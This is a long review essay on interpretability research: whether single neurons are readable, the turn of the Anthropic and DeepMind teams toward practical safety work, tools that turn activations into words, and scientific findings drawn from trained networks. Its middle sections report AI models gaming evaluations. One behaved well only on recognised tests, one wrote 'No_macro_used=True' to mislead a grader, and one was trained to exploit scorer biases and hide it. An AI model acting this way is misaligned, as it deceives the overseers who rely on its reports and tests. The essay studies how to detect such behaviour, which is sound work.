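Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that giving up on single neurons had been a mistake. Cammarata had worked on *Zoom In*, where the team assumed that InceptionV1 stored a car feature in a group of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata looked again and found that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same form.

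The neurons in the network's last layer had also seemed to be arbitrary mixtures, which Cammarata blames on faults in the network's design. After later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for mixed neurons in this kind of network, though it depends on a person's judgement of which neurons make sense.

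Cammarata thinks some neurons have been misread, including the famous one that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He explains most such neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something related, and then from that to something else. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things. If the cat and car neuron developed in this way, a series of intermediate steps once connected cats' faces to the fronts of cars. The images that Olah and colleagues generated in 2017 showed the two as separate things, but they came from the trained network, so they can't show how the neuron developed. Cammarata retrained a network of the original design and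 watched its least interpretable neurons extend to related subjects, but the retrained network may not contain the same cat and car neuron.

There is some evidence, however, that a shortage of room may still matter in some networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons in each block are active at once. Most of its neurons have one clear meaning, and the researchers used the model to trace how compression produces polysemantic neurons.

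A neuron in a current language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from China, Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

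Better tools and newer models account for some of this difference, but so do the choices of what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Counting positive and negative activations separately also makes a neuron with two unrelated jobs look cleaner if one job is positive and the other negative. Cammarata presents the figure as a broad indication.

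### Measuring what neurons do

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons were easier to work with than expected, since tracing a circuit takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Neurons are part of the model itself, so a circuit made of them needs no replacement model and no corrections for its errors.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, also from Goodfire. The model is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So its prediction for a given token depends mostly on a small share of the neurons.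 That makes the neurons easier to study, but the function of a rarely active neuron can still be hard to work out. The increase in error could also be large on unusual texts even though the average is small.

They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Another language model read the description and judged whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a vague description such as "ships" would often be enough.
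- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. It is a harder test than detection, because the prediction has to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.
- **Writing.** From the description, an agent wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

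The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. The results may also depend on the texts they used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the same tests run on nonsense, jailbreaks and new patterns introduced in the prompt. Such unusual inputs matter most to people who want to understand a model so they can anticipate its failures.

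In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates a neuron and what the neuron does to the rest of the model. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these lists with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers.

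One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

The test checks only whether a neuron contributes unrelated concepts at once, so a neuron that contributed them at different times would pass. Someone reading a single circuit, though, would usually need to know only which concept the neuron was contributing there. The result also shows little about how easily people can predict when a neuron will be active. No single neuron holds a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related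 to it.

On practical tasks, neurons have so far done about as well as earlier tests of autoencoders suggested they would. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

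### A smaller share, but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues' figures on sparsity came from one model. A reply in late November 2026, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measurement to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons it had to keep on each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. They report these figures for the four families of ordinary models, which send every token through all their neurons:

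| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many of them.

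inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues had studied. They had left one block, which processes every token, untouched and out of the count. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixtures of experts, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before sending them to different blocks. The researchers have not yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

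These results don't contradict Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, despite the reply's title, because the researchers counted neurons without trying to label them. Their next project is to study the labels. By their count, even if every label were perfect, a person reading one per second would need more than three days to get through the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token.

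## How researchers' aims changed, from full understanding to useful partial readings

Two leading interpretability teams were moving away from trying to explain whole models while Goodfire and its critics were counting neurons. They now mostly look for partial readings of a model's internal state that help with a particular job, such as finding out why it misbehaved.

### An "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out high hopes for the older goal of full understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted researchers to be able to give a finished model the equivalent of a brain scan that had a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks and many other problems. Engineers would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor repeats an MRI to see whether a treatment is working. Amodei said he would "bet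 strongly" on reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The 2027 goal requires less than full understanding, because people can detect a problem without explaining it. Linear probes already detected harmful requests very well, though they explained almost nothing about them. But Amodei's confidence came mainly from recent work on features and circuits. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them. He also worried AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

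Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once shared the view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he disagreed with it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had changed strategy and stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because its own progress and other people's had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still copied activations imperfectly, with no sign that the errors would go away. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts often compensated, so the experiment didn't clearly show what the first part did. Models had also begun to work as agents, whose behaviour depends on many rounds of text and on results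 from outside tools, as well as on what happens inside the network for any one token.

The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of prompts, one that suggested a test and one that did not, and subtracted the model's activations for the second from those for the first. This gave them a direction v for "this is a test". While the model ran, they replaced its activations h with

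h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, but the researchers did not need to know. The field had spent years on autoencoder features, yet they did no better than this one subtraction. The 8% may not be the model's true rate, because changing the activations might itself cause some bad behaviour. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is distinguishing such side effects from the model's previously hidden behaviour.

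The Google DeepMind team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first. It learned this partly from its work in 2024, when it judged new autoencoders by how accurately they copied activations with few features. No one could say how accurate a copy had to be, or what a better copy would let people do. The team described full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", and wanted people to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks.

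Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and researchers need to find out why. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's written output will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

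Google DeepMind's team changed course largely because it was getting no closer to full understanding, while Lindsey puts more emphasis on the urgency of other work. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. Its new priorities are closer to Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting problems than to his hope for a scan that reveals everything. Work on these priorities relies on methods Anthropic had developed during the year, two of which turn activations into words.

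### Describing activations in sentences

The features of a sparse autoencoder need labels before anyone can read them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the features with ordinary text. Their method needs two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers record the list of activations h that one token produces in one layer of the original model.
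2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only z and produces its best guess at the activations, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over many tokens.

If a description leaves out something important, the activations should be harder to rebuild from it. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

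The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

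The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt had reached the word "vodka", the first obvious clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. This finding is strong evidence for the descriptions because the faulty data existed independently of them.

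Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. At the end of the first line, the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half of the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

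Much of the interest in the method comes from the possibility that it may show what a model's written output leaves out. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the method's descriptions described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

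The researchers couldn't check directly what a model believed, so they tested whether their measure of test awareness moved in the right direction. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, it showed awareness in 4% of responses. Measured awareness fell or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. But in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model had expressed openly. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare situations, but not to estimate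 the probability that a model thinks it is in a test.

The verbalizer often makes things up. For a passage about Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Its claims about the general theme are right more often than its claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so these patterns may not hold for claims about what the model was planning.

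An auditing experiment shows why the verbalizer's knowledge also matters. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause. With the verbalizer's descriptions, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, while autoencoder features did not reliably help. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it already knew about the biases. It may therefore add knowledge that the activations did not contain, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what the model was thinking about at a particular token, though not for an auditor who only wants to find the cause.

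The method is also slow. It generates a description of several hundred tokens for every token, so reading a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens produces a list of single words instead of sentences, and doesn't need a second language model to write the list. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens lists the words that a middle layer's activations would make the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average text.

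The calculation starts with a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the later layers and affects the final activations at position t and every later position t′. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, one for each pair of numbers in the two lists. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

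They multiply h by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. They take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the last step to the middle layer's activations, as if all layers represented words in the same way.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens's readings included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for these words could bring out harmful behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

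Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers altered what the lens read as "Spanish" while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. Claude's answer to a question that depended on the language changed to "Victor Hugo", but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. So the representation the lens read affected what the model could report and reason about, but the model had another route for writing the language. A clean reading therefore doesn't rule out that the model is using a concept in some other way.

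*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the first route with a theory of the human mind in which a "global workspace" makes a small selection of information available for deliberate thought. The comparison is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens can miss concepts for several reasons. It has entries only for concepts that can be expressed as a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Averaging may also hide effects. In Network A, the output changes with x1 at a slope of 1 when the sum of the inputs is between 0 and 1, and at a slope of −1 when the sum is above 1. If half of the examples fall in each range, the average slope is 0, even though x1 affects the output every time. Similarly, a concept could disappear from the readings if it makes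 a word more likely in some texts and less likely in others.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey also found that some positions in a text contribute very noisy values to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Outside tests have been less favourable. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compared the original version of the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger. Models this old and small may have little of the reasoning that Anthropic found in Claude, so the result doesn't refute those findings. But it counts against the explanation that the lens works by correcting for differences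 between layers, because GPT-2 also has layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had requested, also warns that the set of directions the lens finds is at best an approximation of the space in which the model reasons, and shouldn't be confused with it.

### Is full understanding still the right goal?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers were wrong to expect to explain large models in terms of small mechanisms. Scientists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and there may be no accurate summary short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to a decade of methods, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, that had raised great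 hopes and then disappointed. They preferred to work from the top down, by studying and learning to control patterns spread over many neurons.

The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of what they had in mind. Their argument gives reason to doubt that anyone will ever read a complete account of a large model. It gives less reason to doubt that parts of one can be explained, since researchers have already explained the circuits for quotation marks and brackets, although those came from small models built to be readable.

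Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a reason to keep trying for more than partial readings. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Winer works, wants to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it fail. Suppose a model fails only when 30 independent yes-or-no conditions all hold, each with a probability of one half. The chance of failure is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, but someone who knew the mechanism could calculate the risk without running any tests. The verbalizer and the Jacobian lens can't do this, because they read activations produced by actual text.

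ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the risk, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. Winer lists the methods that researchers would still have to develop to do this. The plan avoids part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection because no person would have to read the whole explanation, but a computer would still need an accurate one.

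Other critics thought the new strategy lacked ambition. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that large parts of AI safety no longer even aspired to work that could solve misalignment, and saw pragmatic interpretability as more of the same. A focus on practical tasks may also lead researchers to neglect questions that they can't yet test with a task. Google DeepMind aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. Researchers then look for a task that can confirm what they found, and move on if there is none. The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 took months, and few people would have predicted after two weeks that the team could rebuild the circuit by hand.

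Google DeepMind replies that tasks can themselves measure understanding. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and see whether colleagues discover it, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The team admits that tasks can also mislead, since a lie detector that responds only to the thought "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss more careful deception. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) had already defined the field's aim as understanding mechanisms to achieve "concrete scientific and engineering goals".

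Outsiders often see only a model's outputs, a limit that Barez and colleagues included in their November 2026 survey and that affects both sides. Anthropic has released versions of both its tools for open models, so anyone can test the methods on those models, as in the GPT-2 experiment. But only people with access to Claude's activations can reproduce Anthropic's findings in Claude.

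## What science has learned from inside trained networks

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now look inside models mostly to make them safer. In 2016, scientists such as Innocente and Tyka hoped instead that people could learn what a network had learned about the world. For that, the network has to have learned something people don't know, and someone has to extract it and check that it holds outside the training data.

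### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can. The researchers trained it on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999. In both groups, given a randomly chosen man and woman, it rated the man's eye as more likely to be male 97% of the time. It also estimated patients' ages with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with about 7 years for guessing the average age every time. Its blood pressure estimates were a smaller improvement over guessing the average.

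The researchers made saliency maps to find out which parts of the eye mattered, and showed the maps to ophthalmologists who did not know what each one was meant to explain. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, less powerful networks trained for this purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97. They also don't show how the highlighted areas differ between men and women.

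Other groups had trouble matching the score. In a 2020 letter, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported only 0.80 on photographs from a varied group of hospital patients. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.93 on photographs like those in training, but the network was right only 78.6% of the time on photographs from elsewhere. It did better on healthy eyes (85.4%) than on eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision (69.4%). That suggests the fovea contains part of the signal, although the maps from Poplin's group had highlighted the optic disc. Networks can therefore predict sex from retinal photographs, but the best score probably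 depended partly on which collections of photographs were used.

### From a saliency map to a fact about eyes

Once people knew that men's and women's retinas differed, they could look for the differences without examining a network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to identify sex from features that eye specialists already measured, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the blood vessels. A simple statistical model combining these features scored 0.78 in young adults. For example, women's retinas reflected more green and blue light, and their optic discs were more oval.

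Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, objected that this attempt had tried about 40 measurements on one set of photographs without allowing for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Nor was it clear that a network used the same features. Their own procedure started from a network and used new photographs at each later stage:

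1. They trained and tested an image network with 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes in case some diseases were more common in one sex.
2. They looked at pictures produced by several explanation methods and wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Each guess had to be something they could measure.
3. They measured these things in 100 new photographs. Nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant.
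4. They tested the nine again on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. Five held up.

In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Some of these five findings overlap, since longer vessels tend to branch more often. The darker area fits the earlier finding about green and blue light, so it may be a rediscovery.

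The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in a brief training session. Beforehand, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterward, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect.

This is probably the clearest example so far of people learning something from a network. It also avoids the main weakness of saliency maps, because the researchers used the maps only to form guesses, which they then tested on eyes. A misleading map would have wasted some of their time. With this approach, though, nobody knows whether the network uses these five differences, or what else it uses. Doctors have little need to read a patient's sex from the retina. Delavari and colleagues chose the task because medical collections nearly always record sex, and they hope to use the procedure to find signs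 of heart and brain disease.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reported a similarly surprising result. Their networks predicted patients' self-reported race from medical images in which radiologists know of no sign of race. The scores were 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays from outside the training collection and 0.81 for mammograms.

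The researchers tested the obvious explanations one at a time. Predictions from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and predictions from the patients' diseases or from breast density scored 0.61, far too low to account for the result. They also filtered out either the fine detail or the coarse shapes in the X-rays, and covered up different regions. The networks could still do the task, so the signal was not confined to any one region that a saliency map could have marked.

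William Lotter found part of the answer in 2024. The settings hospitals used to take and process the X-rays influenced the networks' predictions, and these settings differed somewhat between racial groups in the collections he studied. That part of the signal comes from the hospitals rather than the patients' bodies, like the scanner trace that might have misled the network in Vedaldi's mammogram example. Nobody has fully explained the rest. Meanwhile, a network that diagnoses disease could detect a patient's race and use it without its developers noticing.

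### Formulas from the parts of a network

Physicists would prefer to get a formula out of a network. Eureqa had searched for formulas directly in data. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer and colleagues (2020) made the search easier by training a network with separate parts, then looking for a formula for each part. With ten kinds of building block, a formula of twenty blocks has 10^20 possible sequences. If the network splits that formula into two halves of ten blocks, the program has to search only 2 × 10^10.

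Lemos, Cranmer and colleagues applied this to real planets in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022):

1. They built a network in which one part takes two bodies and computes the force between them. The rest of the calculation is fixed. It adds up all the forces on a body and divides by the body's mass to get its acceleration.
2. They trained the network on 30 years of motion of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. The masses were unknown, and training adjusted them along with the weights.
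3. They fed many pairs of bodies through the trained part, recorded the forces, and searched for a short formula that reproduced them.

The formula was Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G·m1·m2 / r²

where m1 and m2 are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. Training had also found good values for the masses, relative to one another.

The network had less to work out than Newton did, because the researchers had built much of the physics into it. They assumed his second and third laws of motion, and that the force does not depend on the bodies' absolute positions or on which way the axes point. They also knew which formula they were hoping for. Rediscovering a known law is still a useful test, because people can check the method's answer, but it doesn't show whether anyone could choose such a suitable design for a problem with no known solution.

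For the 2020 paper, researchers also trained a network on a simulation of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. They extracted a previously unknown formula from the network for how concentrated dark matter is at a given place, depending on the mass of the structures nearby. The formula predicted better than the network on data unlike the training data, which is a good sign that the formula captured something general and the network had added quirks of its own. But all of the data came from the simulation, so astronomers would still have to check the formula against real observations.

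### Proteins and Alzheimer's disease

Biologists train networks on huge numbers of protein or DNA sequences. Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to one of these networks in *InterPLM* (2025) and found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a single layer. Many matched things biologists had already catalogued, such as the places where proteins bind other molecules. Most of these findings are rediscoveries, learned from sequences alone, without the catalogue's labels. Some features were also active on proteins whose catalogue entries lacked the matching label, which gives biologists a list of likely omissions to check.

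In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente studied a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They concluded that the network relied heavily on the length of the fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but it was new as a sign of Alzheimer's. A simpler classifier built on this finding also worked on a separate group of patients, which makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of one set of samples, though it doesn't explain why the lengths differ. Fragment lengths can also change with how a laboratory stores and processes blood. Given the X-ray case, the result would be more convincing if it held in samples that different laboratories had handled in the same way.

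### Teaching chess champions what AlphaZero knows

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations. It may also have concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

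Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts that people lack and tried to teach them:

1. They took two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. These positions probably call for something AlphaZero learned late.
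2. AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers recorded a layer's activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) and along worse ones (z⁻). They then looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that v·z⁺ is greater than v·z⁻ at every step. Such a direction stands for something the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
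3. They collected other positions that fit the same direction and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero, which had rarely chosen the right moves there. They kept the direction only if this student improved on the rest. Nearly all the candidates, 97.6%, failed at this stage.
4. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the activations that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and then from those of AlphaZero's own games. If the human games did as well, they discarded it. This removed another 27.1%.

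The last step is a rough test of novelty, since grandmasters may know an idea that is missing from their games because it is too risky for a person to play.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, then tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts each. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

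| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score for the 13 concepts went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten a knight's square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. White stands better after this trade because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, and would be lost without it. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster improved from none out of four to two out of four, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

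Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves in general, rather than these particular concepts. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this. The researchers made that comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions than from positions that illustrated a concept. But training on one concept also improved its play in unrelated positions, so part of the benefit was general.

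They also struggled to say what the concepts were. They could describe the bishop's manoeuvre in one puzzle, but admitted that it was not clear what that puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from cases, without having it fully put into words, which is how Mallat says doctors learn much of their craft. A chess player can win games with such knowledge, but Innocente wanted to be able to say what the difference is.

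### Solutions that no physicist understands

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that physics may have to do without such statements. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises his view from an excerpt of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science".

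Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an early example of this. An AI model found a better design for detectors of gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, but nobody understands why the design works. The difficulty is in the design itself, which engineers can already read part by part, so opening the network that produced it might not help much. Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps using AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

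Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the AlphaZero study, thinks people may have to learn from networks as pupils learn from a teacher. She borrows from educational psychology the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. World champions could learn AlphaZero's ideas because they were only just beyond what the champions already understood. Much of what networks have learned may be too far beyond anyone's current understanding to be taught this way.

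Huckins also writes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to colleagues. The ophthalmologists' case suggests that this is too pessimistic for some fields. Retinal photographs worked well as puzzles because the patients' records contained the answers. The researchers had also put the differences into words first, so the ophthalmologists could pass them on. Teaching by example seems harder for detector design, where there may be only one good solution to study.

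### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematicians can confirm that an AI's answer is right even if nobody understands it. A network can write its result as a proof that a program such as Lean checks line by line, so nobody has to trust the network or look inside it. The sanity checks and ablations that other fields need are unnecessary here, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the network found it.

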